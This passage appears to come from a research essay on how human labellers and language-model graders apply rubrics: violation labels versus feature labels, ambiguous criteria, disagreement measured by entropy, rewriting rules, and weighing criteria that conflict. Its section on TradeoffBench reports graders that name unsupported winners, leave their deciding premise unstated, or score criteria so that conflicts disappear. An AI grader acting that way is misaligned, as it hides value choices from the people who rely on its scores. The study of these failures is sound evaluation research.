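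The rule group's answers could also be the distorted ones. In *Excuse Validation*, Turri and Blouw gave people stories about someone who breaks a rule through no fault of their own. In one, Doreen drives at 60 miles per hour where the limit is 55 because her faulty speedometer shows 55. Participants had to answer correctly that the limit was 55 and that she was driving at 60. Even so, across five such stories, only about half agreed that the person had acted incorrectly in any sense. When Turri and Blouw asked other participants whether the person broke the rules, 56% said yes.

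No fact in these stories is in doubt, so caution about the evidence can't justify the answer "no". Turri and Blouw think people deny the violation to avoid indirectly blaming someone who doesn't deserve it. If the same happens in grading, a labeller might mark a moralising answer as compliant because it was kindly meant. A developer who treats violation labels as the truth would then train a grader to repeat the mistake.

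The parallel with Balagopalan's experiment is incomplete, since a photo of a fried lunch contains no excuse. Turri and Blouw also found that people readily report violations when there is nothing to excuse. In a short story about a chess player who takes 45 seconds over a move when the limit is 30, at least 95% said that he broke the rules, even when he mistakenly believed that the limit was 60 seconds. People don't seem to avoid the word "violation" in general, so the gap for meals and dogs probably depends on features that are themselves doubtful, which fits benefit of the doubt better than excuses.

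The rule group may also have considered the purpose of each code, as Fuller would expect. For example, they may have thought a big but placid dog was fine in an apartment. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, found that a rule's text influenced people's verdicts more than its purpose did, but that the purpose mattered too, especially in quick judgements. Purpose is probably not the full explanation, though, because in the check on context, people who knew the purpose but not the rule still reported more violations than the rule group did.

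Balagopalan and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that normative judgement "cannot be neatly decomposed into factual prediction and rule application". The experiment supports this for yes-or-no feature labels and a plain if-then rule, even with a word such as "large", which isn't a thick term. But their explanation suggests a different decomposition, in which labellers would report how sure they were of each feature and the rule's owner would choose how much certainty a violation requires. The judgement about how bad each kind of mistake would be would then be explicit and separate from the description. The experiment recorded only yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't show whether this method would reproduce people's verdicts.

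Human institutions don't always establish the facts first either. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that juries usually deliver a verdict without first reporting what they found, and that US Supreme Court justices vote before one of them writes the reasons. The labels a rubric's owner should collect depend on what the score is for. The clinic should ask its staff about violations if it wants a grader that decides as they would when points are at stake. To check the 150-word limit, it should count the words.

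The clinic could guard against excuses by letting labellers record them separately from violations. In Turri and Blouw's later experiments, almost everyone was willing to say that the person broke the rules "unintentionally". A labeller could similarly write that an answer moralises but the remark was kindly meant, and the clinic could decide whether the excuse should affect the score.

### Labelling by opinion and by guideline

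Labels also depend on whose standard the labeller is supposed to use. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive labelling, which asks people for their own view, from prescriptive labelling, which asks them to apply a view someone else has written down. Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, for labels that report features. The questions below apply both distinctions to the paracetamol answer.

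| Question to the labeller | Name in the literature |
|---|---|
| Do you personally find this answer moralising? | Descriptive (Röttger) |
| Does this answer meet the clinic's written definition of moralising? | Prescriptive (Röttger) |
| Does this answer comment on the patient's drinking? | Descriptive (Balagopalan) |
| Does this answer break the clinic's rule against moralising? | Normative (Balagopalan) |

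Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group gave their personal opinions. Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, answered the same question with only a short definition.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
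|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

For the opinion group, the figures imply a chance agreement of about 67%, so 73.9% is only a small improvement on chance.

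The control group's result is the most relevant to rubrics, because its members had instructions to apply criteria yet agreed no more than people who were giving their own opinions. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with so little guidance tend to use their own views. A criterion such as "appropriate tone" gives a labeller even less guidance than a short definition does. Detailed guidelines raised agreement a great deal, but Röttger and colleagues expect some subjectivity to remain, because labellers have to fill the inevitable gaps in guidelines with personal judgement.

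Balagopalan and colleagues argue that, as they define the term, both of Röttger's methods are descriptive, because even the labellers who had guidelines were classifying posts, not deciding whether someone had broken a policy. High agreement on a definition therefore doesn't show that the labellers would find violations at the same rate. Hisada's physicians, who judged whether responses met criteria, might likewise have agreed more or less often if they had been asked whether a response should lose points.

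### Language models as labellers

No published study seems to have repeated Balagopalan's experiment with language models in place of people. The closest is an early test by Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024). *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* describes how they showed three models frames from 928 home surveillance videos and asked, in separate prompts, "Is there a crime happening?" and "Should the police be called?" Each model answered each question three times per video.

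Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet identified a crime in 12% of its responses but recommended calling the police in 44%. Google's Gemini 1.0 never gave a clear "yes" to the question about crime, yet it recommended calling the police in 46%. The normative question produced harsher answers than the factual one, the opposite of what Balagopalan and colleagues found in people. The two designs aren't equivalent, because Jain and colleagues gave the models no rule linking the questions, and a person can reasonably call the police about a suspected crime. The cost formula allows for this reversal. If missing a burglary seems worse than a wasted call, $b$ exceeds $a$ and the threshold falls below one half.

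More recent comparisons had graders and people answer the same question. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two graders and three people judged whether responses conformed to documented cultural norms. The people accepted 59.0%, and the graders accepted 48.6% and 49.5%. But *UDHRBench* (2026), which has models judge compliance with human rights, found that Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly reported them, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Developers therefore can't assume that a grader will be as lenient as people, or that every grader needs correcting in the same direction.

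Anyone who repeats the experiment with language models will have to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the wording. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question about a legal text could lead a model to a very different conclusion. Models can also respond too little to changes in the question. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gave models one moderation criterion at a time and found that they often returned the same judgement even when the criteria called for different ones. Such a model might show no gap between feature labels and violation labels because its answers hardly depend on which kind of label the prompt requests.

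## How graders settle what a vague criterion means

A grader has to interpret "does not moralise" before it can return "met" or "not met". The remark about drinking passes if only reproach counts as moralising, but fails under the wider definition given earlier. The score sheet shows only the verdict, so a clinic that runs a single grader never learns that the phrase had two readings or which one the grader used.

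Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of several legitimate interpretations of a term, bypassing the discussion in which people would normally work out what the term should mean. The output format often leaves no alternative. When He and colleagues asked language models whether chatbot responses complied with written rules, they required a "yes" or "no" with a confidence from 0 to 100 and allowed no explanation. The models could give a low confidence but had no way to indicate that the answer depended on how the rule was read.

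### Several meanings or no sharp boundary

A grader applying an ambiguous criterion has to choose between its meanings. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models checked responses against OpenAI's model spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. One response offered a detailed home-school science curriculum that fit certain religious views and left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 found no scientific falsehoods in it, while another evaluator reached the opposite verdict on compliance. "Factual" can mean containing nothing false or omitting nothing important, and the curriculum meets only the first standard. Across all the responses they judged, the three evaluators' verdicts had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, which is moderate agreement.

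A vague criterion has a clear enough meaning but an unclear boundary. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books that depict "sex acts", which a law prohibited. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the Bible is a borderline case, since some passages allude to sex acts and it is unclear how explicit a passage has to be to count. Once ChatGPT has answered "yes" or "no", the librarians can't see that the Bible was a close call.

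Each grader seems to interpret a vague criterion in its own fairly steady way. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that individual graders were reasonably consistent with themselves but disagreed substantially with one another, especially about safety and cultural sensitivity. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a similar pattern in essays from the Thai bar exam. Three human examiners and three language models all noticed that a candidate had failed to name a particular citation, but the marking regulation did not specify how many marks to deduct for this. On each of three contested marks for that question, one examiner took a strict view, the other two put the answer in the upper band, and all three models put it in the middle. Since each of these readings fits the regulation, the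 study attributes the variation to the rubric rather than the raters.

Steady disagreement is easy to miss. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, score disagreement about a case as

$$d = 4\,\bar{x}\,(1-\bar{x})$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average probability of a positive verdict across raters. Suppose two graders each pass the remark about drinking half the time. The average is 0.5 and $d$ is 1, the maximum. If one grader always passes it and the other always fails it, $d$ is also 1. Dong and colleagues therefore split the score into a part that comes from raters' own indecision and a part that comes from differences between them. A clinic that ran one grader ten times would notice the indecision, but it would mistake a steady reading for a settled question.

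### Fifty-six rules and five judges

He et al. measured how often models disagree about whether a response complies with a rule. They reworded 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models as requirements, such as "Your response must minimize existential risks for humanity." Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged each rule separately against 1,000 conversations from WildChat. The researchers then used the full set of 5,000 conversations to test the five rules that the models disagreed about most.

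Their measure of disagreement is entropy, which is 0 when all the verdicts are the same and 1 when they divide evenly:

$$H = -\sum_{y} p_y \log_2 p_y$$

Here $p_y$ is the share of the panel that returned verdict $y$. If all five models say "yes", then $H = -1 \times \log_2 1 = 0$. If three say "yes" and two say "no",

$$H = -(0.6 \log_2 0.6 + 0.4 \log_2 0.4) \approx 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971$$

With five yes-or-no verdicts, the entropy is 0 bits if the panel is unanimous, 0.722 if it splits 4–1, and 0.971 if it splits 3–2. A single dissenter therefore raises the entropy most of the way to its maximum. If the average over many conversations is 0.5, the panel split in between about half and 70% of them.

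For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed in 94% of conversations on the rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and fair treatment. The average entropy for that rule was 0.81, which implies a 3–2 split in about half of all conversations. They disagreed in 86% on the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". At the low end, they disagreed in 21% on the rule about respecting freedom of thought, expression and religion.

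Part of this disagreement probably comes from the rewording. Anthropic's originals ask which of two responses does more for equality, and a grader can usually find some basis for a comparison. The reworded rule asks whether a single response clearly recognises a right to equality, but most everyday chats have nothing to do with equality. If a user wants a spreadsheet formula, the answer fails under a grader that requires an explicit acknowledgement and passes under one that accepts silence. He and colleagues note that training methods of this kind don't check whether a rule applies to the situation. Rubric graders face the same choice whenever a criterion doesn't fit a prompt, so the disagreement is real, but it may be about how to score an irrelevant criterion rather than about equality.

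The researchers also tested whether the models had a default way of reading rules. They gave each model a narrow instruction, to follow the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at a purpose, and a broad one, to apply the rule in whatever way best served its purpose, even if that meant departing from the literal text. Where the two instructions produced opposite verdicts, the researchers checked which verdict matched the one the model gave without any instruction. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, but this depended on the rule, and most read the requirement to be "ethical and moral", avoiding toxicity and racism, more narrowly. He and colleagues conclude that "the absence of an explicit strategy does not constitute a neutral interpretive baseline".

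### Prescribing a way of reading

One remedy that He and colleagues tested is to keep the rule's wording and give every grader an instruction for interpreting it. They wrote twelve such instructions, including the narrow and broad ones, based on the canons that American judges use to interpret statutes. Under one canon, any list in a rule is complete, so the rule excludes whatever the list omits. Under another, every word adds meaning. The table gives the panel's average entropy for the five most divisive rules.

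| Rule, shortened | No instruction | Narrow | Broad | Lowest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 (lists are complete) |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 (every word adds something) |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 (lists are complete) |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 (broad, or make all parts fit together) |
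| Show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 (make all parts fit together) |

Most instructions reduced disagreement, but none worked best for every rule. For the rule about humanity's benefit, all twelve instructions lowered the average entropy. With eleven of them, however, the typical rise in entropy in conversations where the panel had been unanimous was larger than the typical fall where it had split. The average still fell because unanimous conversations were rare for this rule. For the equality rule, the panel still split in more than half of the conversations even with the best instruction.

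The clinic could use this method by telling its graders to read "does not moralise" narrowly, but it would still have to decide whether it wants that reading. For the rule about assumptions, entropy was 0.40 under the broad instruction and 0.47 under the narrow one, although the two instructions sometimes lead to opposite verdicts. A developer who picked the broad reading for its lower entropy would be choosing the rule's meaning by how easily models agree on it.

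### Rewriting the rule

The other remedy is to change the text. For this experiment, He and colleagues used a single judge, Qwen2.5-32B, and gave it each of the twelve instructions so that one model stood in for twelve interpreters. A smaller model proposed new wordings. In one version, the researchers showed it three conversations that had divided the interpreters, had it write ten revisions per round for up to ten rounds, and kept the revision with the lowest entropy each round. In the other, they trained it by reinforcement learning, with four fifths of the reward for agreement and one fifth for staying close to the original text.

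The best revisions brought entropy close to zero on the 5,000 conversations.

| Original requirement, shortened | Revision, shortened | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation, property and related rights | Don't infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
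| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The top three revisions turn a duty into a prohibition, which may explain much of their success. Almost any ordinary answer, such as a spreadsheet formula, neither opposes nor condones torture, so it complies with the revised rule however the grader reads it. It is less obvious why the bottom two revisions worked. Entropy alone also doesn't show whether the interpreters now agreed on "yes" or on "no".

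Forbidding approval of something is also different from requiring opposition to it, as He and colleagues acknowledge. A neutral account of the slave trade might break the original requirement to oppose slavery, but it satisfies the revised rule. The researchers asked seven people whether each revision had substantially changed the meaning, and for the revisions in the table a majority said that it hadn't. The version without the reward for staying close to the original did much worse. It turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a requirement for at least one original song or rhyme that promotes safe behaviour. He and colleagues take this as a reason for people to review any rewritten rule.

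The low entropies also don't show that different models would agree on the new wordings. The five rewritten rules weren't the ones that had divided the panel, and the panel had disagreed least about two of them, on torture and freedom of thought. The panel split over the equality rule in 94% of conversations, but Qwen2.5-32B's judgements on that rule barely varied across the twelve instructions. Giving one model twelve instructions evidently misses much of what makes models differ.

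More recently, Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, compared the verdicts of five current graders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with people's. They divided rubrics into smaller criteria and found those on which the graders disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5, given the graders' conflicting reasons, then rewrote these criteria. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way.

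On a set of news summaries, rewriting the contested criteria raised Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, by 0.069 from 0.577. Rewriting the control criteria had almost no such effect. But the graders came no closer to the experts who had rated the same summaries, with an estimated change in rank correlation of −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench and a set of chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the standards Han and Kim had set in advance. HealthBench was a weak test, since the procedure rewrote only five of its 34 types of criterion. Still, the result for the summaries suggests that graders may come to agree on a reading of a rewritten rubric that the rubric's owner doesn't share.

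### Letter and purpose

A rule's wording and its purpose can also supply rival readings. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested how people and models choose between them. One of their rules forbids shoes in an apartment, and its purpose is to keep the floor clean. This gives four kinds of case:

| | Floor stays clean | Floor gets dirty |
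|---|---|---|
| Visitor wears shoes | Brand-new shoes | Dirty boots |
| Visitor is barefoot | Clean feet | Very dirty feet |

The dirty boots go against both the wording and the purpose of the rule, and the clean bare feet go against neither. The new shoes go against only the wording, and the dirty feet go against only the purpose.

In the main experiment, 115 people and four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2) rated how far they agreed that someone had broken a rule, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each saw four rules, including the one about shoes. Both the letter and the purpose of the rules influenced the ratings of people and of every model. To rule out memorised answers, the researchers gave half of the participants and model runs new stories written after the models were trained. People relied slightly less on the letter in the new stories, where its effect fell from 3.08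 points to 2.78. Nunes and colleagues hadn't expected this. All four models shifted in the same direction. In a follow-up with four newer and cheaper models, the median correlation between the models' average ratings and people's was 0.91.

The clearest difference between the models and people was that the models' answers varied less. People's ratings of the same story had an average standard deviation of 1.16, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus, even though the researchers had tuned the models' randomness to match people as closely as possible. A grader's scores can therefore match people's average judgement of the new shoes without showing how much people disagree about them.

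Time pressure also affected people and models differently. In an earlier study, people who had to answer within four seconds gave more weight to purpose, and people who had to wait fifteen seconds gave more weight to the letter. Nunes and colleagues added reminders of these time limits to the models' prompts, but the reminders didn't change how long the models could compute. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 gave the same weight to letter and purpose with either reminder. The other two models changed their answers, though not quite as people had. Claude 3 Opus found a violation in 98% of letter-only cases when told to reflect and 89% when told to hurry, while Gemini Pro found one in 70% and 54%.

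The choice of model also matters. With the same reminder to reflect, Claude 3 Opus found a violation in 24% of the cases that violated a rule's purpose but not its wording, and Gemini Pro found one in 49%. A landlord who replaced Claude with Gemini would get more lenient treatment of new shoes and stricter treatment of dirty feet under the same rule. Extra reasoning doesn't reliably make models agree. When Nunes and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of five models released by July 2026, including GPT-5.5, three showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 5 relied somewhat less on a rule's wording at higher effort.

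In most of these experiments, a rule's wording counted for more than its purpose, whereas He and colleagues found that models lean towards broad readings. The results may differ because "No shoes" has a clear literal meaning, while "minimize existential risks for humanity" leaves much open to interpretation. If so, a grader could read "at most 150 words" literally and "appropriate tone" by its supposed purpose within the same rubric. The stories also stated each rule's purpose. The clinic's rubric doesn't, so its grader would have to guess a criterion's purpose before giving that purpose any weight.

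### Whether graders ought to agree

Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to treating disagreement between graders as noise. They argue that reasonable people differ about what benefits humanity, so a rule that splits the panel in more than 85% of cases leaves a moral choice to whichever model applies it. Nobody can identify who made the choice or appeal against it, and the verdict reads as if it followed from the rule. This is the normative smuggling described earlier. If all five models had agreed, they would still have made a moral choice, but it would have been harder to see, and users might have concluded that the rule had only one correct reading.

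The 85% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because some of those splits probably concern conversations to which the rule barely applies, and others may be mistakes. The rewritten rule on torture is better evidence. Whether a chatbot should denounce slavery when a pupil asks when the slave trade took place is a substantive question, and the rewriting procedure settled it by keeping the wording that produced the most agreement. A committee could have made the same change, but its members would have had to give a reason that others could dispute.

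Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that people and institutions settle ambiguities all the time, and that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful. They think models are a special case because one model's reading can apply to millions of decisions, users tend to take its answer as final, and there are no procedures for challenging it like those for challenging a court or a medical guideline. They also value open wording because it lets people with different aims support the same text. That benefit is uncertain, since Dong and colleagues measured the ambiguity of statements in two large public discussions and found that more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support.

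The main reply is that a reward has to be consistent. He and colleagues warn that when graders switch between readings, the trained model's behaviour can become unstable. Suppose the clinic trains a chatbot with weights B and draws one of five graders at random for each answer, three of which would pass the remark about drinking. The 163-word answer scores 0.90 if its grader passes the remark and 0.50 if not. A shortened version that keeps the remark but meets the word limit scores 1.00 or 0.60. On any single reading, the shorter answer scores higher. But the longer one wins whenever its grader passes the remark and the other answer's grader fails it, which happens in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of comparisons. In those comparisons, training favours the longer answer for no reason the clinic would recognise. Averaging over enough comparisons removes the error but requires more grading.

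This argument shows that the clinic needs one reading, but not which one. Using the same grader throughout could give the clinic a fairly steady reward, but it would train the chatbot on that grader's idea of moralising. He et al. concede that their rewriting method improves consistency but doesn't guarantee that the result matches what the rule's author intended.

### What each side would accept as a good rubric

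He and colleagues consider a rule good if reasonable interpreters apply it the same way, even to difficult cases. They want revisions to stay close to the author's wording, and they want people to confirm that the meaning hasn't changed. They accept some ambiguity, and where the text doesn't settle a case, they would prescribe a way of reading it. Legal systems can use broad standards because courts and agencies check how officials apply them. He and colleagues think vague rules are riskier for AI because it lacks such checks.

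Gur-Arieh and colleagues would judge the rubric together with the way the grader uses it. They would accept a grader that can show several readings, with a short reason for each, or that can decline to give a verdict. They also describe a moderation system in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case. If the verdicts conflict, the system sends the case to the policy's writers. Another suggestion is to give the grader past decisions instead of an abstract definition and ask which one the new case most resembles.

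The clinic could largely satisfy both sides. Its staff could meet, decide that moralising means reproaching the patient, and record the remark about drinking as an example that passes. Graders would then be more likely to agree, and anyone who objected would know whom to ask and what to dispute. The two sides would still differ over what to do when a remark divides the staff. The approach of He and colleagues would be to revise the criterion until such remarks no longer divided the graders. On Gur-Arieh and colleagues' view, the clinic should leave the disagreement visible, which in training might mean dropping the criterion from the score for that answer. The chatbot would then learn nothing from the clinic about such remarks, and its earlier training would determine whether it made them.

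## How graders combine criteria that pull in different directions

Even if the clinic settles what each criterion means and its graders agree on the verdict for each one, they may still disagree about which of two answers is better, because each may do better on different criteria. The table shows this for the travel question from Pan and colleagues, where a longer and a shorter answer explain how to get to campus.

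| Criterion | Longer answer | Shorter answer | Weights 1 | Weights 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | met | not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | met | not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | not met | met | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| At most 12 words | not met | met | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Score of the longer answer | | | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Score of the shorter answer | | | 0.30 | 0.70 |

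These criteria are all clear, and nobody could reasonably dispute the eight verdicts, but the rubric permits both sets of weights, so it does not determine the winner.

When a rubric doesn't settle which answer is better, a grader that names a single winner has added a trade-off premise, a statement of which criterion prevails or by how much. Pan and colleagues call such a verdict silent value completion if the grader doesn't declare the premise. The term describes only the verdict and doesn't imply that the grader holds values or means to hide them.

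### When a rubric supports a winner

Whether a rubric supports a winner is something anyone can calculate. For each criterion $k$, let $x_k$ be 1 if the criterion favours the longer answer, −1 if it favours the shorter one and 0 if it favours neither. With weights $w_k$, the longer answer's lead is

$$w \cdot x = \sum_k w_k x_k$$

The weights that the rubric allows form a set $\mathcal{W}$. They are never negative, they add up to 1, and they respect any limits the rubric's owner has stated, such as "no criterion counts for more than half". The smallest and largest leads that these weights can produce form an interval:

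$$\Big[\min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} w \cdot x,\ \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} w \cdot x\Big]$$

The longer answer wins if the whole interval lies above zero, and the shorter answer wins if it all lies below zero. Otherwise the rubric supports no winner, so an answer wins only if every admissible weighting favours it.

For the travel question, $x = (1, 1, -1, -1)$. The longer answer's lead is 0.35 + 0.35 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.40 under weights 1 and −0.40 under weights 2. The rubric allows every mixture of the two. Moving a share $t$ of the way from weights 1 to weights 2 gives a lead of $0.40 - 0.80t$, so the interval runs from −0.40 to 0.40 and there is no winner. Halfway along, each criterion has a weight of 0.25 and the answers tie.

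The paracetamol question can produce the same conflict. Suppose a new answer is short, friendly and free of remarks about drinking, but tells the patient to ask a pharmacist about the dose. The original answer scores 0.70 to the new one's 0.50 under the pharmacist's weights, but 0.50 to 0.80 under the clinic's. If the pharmacist and the clinic share a rubric without agreeing on weights, the original answer could score anywhere from 0.30 below the new one to 0.20 above it.

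Many rubrics state no weights. If every criterion must count for something but could count for any amount, the test reduces to the strict Pareto rule, under which an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Adding limits to the weights can produce a winner where there was none, but it can never reverse one the rubric already supported. For example, if the clinic declares that the dose carries at least 60% of the weight, the original paracetamol answer leads by at least 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20, so it wins because of a weight the clinic has stated openly.

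### Graders that break a stated rule

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether graders decline to pick a winner when the rubric doesn't support one. Its tasks are simple enough for a program to check every criterion. In one, the question is whether 66 or 11 is larger, and both answers correctly say 66. One answer includes the two supporting facts that the rubric requires but exceeds the nine-word limit. The other stays within the limit but leaves out one of the facts. The remaining criteria concern the format and a required word.

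The graders in the main experiment were six open-weight models running without step-by-step reasoning. They received the strict Pareto rule and a list showing which answer each of the five criteria favoured, but not the answers themselves. The prompt prohibited inferring weights or priorities or taking a majority vote, and it included a separate label for undecided cases.

All six models gave the correct label for all 2,566 pairs in which one answer won under the rule and all 289 pairs in which the answers were equal. But Mistral-Small-24B named a winner that the rule didn't allow in 9% of the 1,345 conflicts, four other models did so in 10 to 26%, and GLM-4-9B did so in 81%.

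Most of these verdicts don't reflect a stable preference. When the researchers swapped the two answers, GLM-4-9B picked whichever came first in 766 of the conflicts, even when this reversed its verdict. Only about a quarter of the six models' unsupported verdicts named the same answer in both orders. All 577 of these stable verdicts favoured the answer that was ahead on more criteria, although the prompt had forbidden deciding by majority. When the criteria split evenly, no model made a stable choice. Pan and colleagues caution that this pattern doesn't show how the models reached their verdicts.

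Counting criteria is a trade-off premise like any other, though it may seem neutral. An answer that is better on four criteria out of five leads by 0.60 if all five have equal weight, but trails by 0.20 if the fifth has a weight of 0.6. The count also depends on how the author divided up the rubric. If the clinic replaced "appropriate tone" with separate criteria for brusqueness, condescension and chumminess, tone would count three times instead of once. Equal weighting is nonetheless the usual default in rubric grading, according to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026).

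The prompt in this experiment was unusually strict. When an ordinary prompt asked the same six models which answer was better overall and allowed a tie, they named a winner in 97 to 100% of the 849 conflicts the researchers compared. That prompt allowed them to name a winner, but the rubric still didn't support their verdicts.

### Why reasoning fixes only part of the problem

Step-by-step reasoning nearly eliminated violations of the stated rule. The researchers tested three models with reasoning enabled on every possible combination of results. Each of the five criteria can favour one answer, the other or neither, which gives $3^5 = 243$ combinations, of which 180 are conflicts. Testing each conflict in both orders, with three ways of presenting the results and three runs per model, produced 9,720 verdicts, of which two were unsupported. In one, the model overlooked a criterion, and in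 the other it noted a four-to-one conflict but still chose the answer that most criteria favoured. The models also got every case with a clear answer right, so they weren't avoiding violations by refusing to decide.

When Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning, it named an unsupported winner in 79% of conflicts if the results were laid out as a row of labels, and in 8% if the same information was in a table. This difference suggests that many of the original errors came from misreading the results rather than from giving one criterion more weight.

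The researchers then gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger model, the full answers from 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. It named no winner in any of the 400 presentations when the prompt contained the strict Pareto rule. When the prompt left the trade-off open, it named a winner in 176 presentations, although it could have declined, as it did in 220 others. In all 176, it reported the conflict between criteria before choosing.

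What made it choose seems to have been the number of criteria on each side.

| Split of the criteria | Presentations | Share with a named winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | 148 | 5% |
| 2 against 2 | 24 | 8% |
| 2 against 1 | 156 | 66% |
| 3 against 2 | 6 | 83% |
| 3 against 1 | 42 | 83% |
| 4 against 1 | 24 | 96% |

Whenever the criteria split unevenly and GPT-6.1-sol named a winner, it chose the answer that most criteria favoured. It stated a premise in 52 of the 176 cases, most often that one answer was ahead on more criteria. It stated none in 119, and the other five were ambiguous. The standard was generous, since any remark that one criterion mattered more counted as a premise. In 52 of the 119 cases without a stated premise, the model wrote no explanation.

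Under the strict Pareto rule, the correct answer to every conflict between criteria is to name no winner, and a model that reads the criteria carefully will find it. When the prompt leaves the trade-off open, careful reading shows only that the criteria conflict. Further reasoning about the answers can't show whether brevity matters more than completeness to whoever wrote the rubric, because that information isn't in the prompt. A better reasoner can notice the gap and either decline to name a winner or state what it assumed. If it names a winner without stating its assumption, it is still deciding on that person's behalf which criterion matters more.

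Getting the grader to state its premise may be easier than closing the gap. The open prompt allowed an explanation but didn't ask for the premise, and the tasks gave the model little to discuss. In a smaller test on real chatbot responses, GPT-6.1-sol reported 37 conflicts, named a winner in 36 and stated a premise in 29. Instructing the grader to state its premise might prevent most of the remaining omissions. The clinic would then know what the grader had assumed, though it might not agree.

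### Conflicts that disappear before anyone weighs them

A grader can also avoid a trade-off by scoring the criteria so that they don't conflict. Pan and colleagues found 23 pairs of chatbot responses on which four human raters agreed that different criteria favoured different responses. Four reasoning models scored each pair in both orders under the strict Pareto rule. Because the raters saw a conflict in every pair, a model that scored the criteria as they did would never have named a winner.

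GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of its 45 valid verdicts, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 35 of 46. Each winner followed correctly from the model's own scores. For example, where people thought one response was more helpful and the other more truthful, a model might score them as equally truthful and choose the more helpful one. The model would then have broken no rule, and its score sheet would show no trade-off that anyone could question.

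In the clinic's case, a grader that scored the original paracetamol answer highly for giving the dose might score its remark on drinking more leniently. The experiment can't show whether the models did something like this or responded to different features of the answers than the raters did, and 23 pairs are too few to show how common the problem is. Either way, a clinic that audits only the final step, from criterion scores to winner, could find nothing wrong with a grader that never reports the conflicts the clinic's staff would see.

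### Three checks on a verdict

Pan and colleagues propose keeping three questions apart, an approach they call identified-first evaluation:

- Does every weighting that the rubric allows favour the same winner?
- If not, has someone declared the premise that decides the case?
- Does the verdict match the judgement of the person whose standards it is meant to represent?

Passing one check doesn't guarantee passing another. The researchers showed this for the last question using human ratings instead of a language model grader. The ratings came from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and then give an overall preference. When they applied the strict Pareto rule to a rater's own scores, the winner contradicted that rater's overall preference in 16 of 2,707 cases, or 0.6%. When they replaced the rater's scores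 with the average of the other three people's, it did so in 780 cases, or 28.8%. A single other rater's scores did about as badly, so averaging wasn't the cause.

The rule worked perfectly both times, but the scores came from different people. A grader that scores criteria like a typical rater may therefore still misrepresent the clinic's own staff. The 0.6% figure probably makes the raters look slightly better than they are, since people may adjust their criterion scores to fit an overall preference they already have.

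The MultiPref data also show that people resolve conflicts between criteria differently when a rubric doesn't say how. On seven of the 23 pairs where raters agreed that the criteria conflicted, raters who agreed about which response each criterion favoured still preferred different responses overall. This never happened on the 50 pairs without a conflict. Some of the seven disagreements may have arisen because raters differed on how much better one response was on a criterion, but in four of them the raters who disagreed had given identical scores. No grader could match all of those raters, so someone would have to decide whose priorities it should follow.

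### What a declared premise buys

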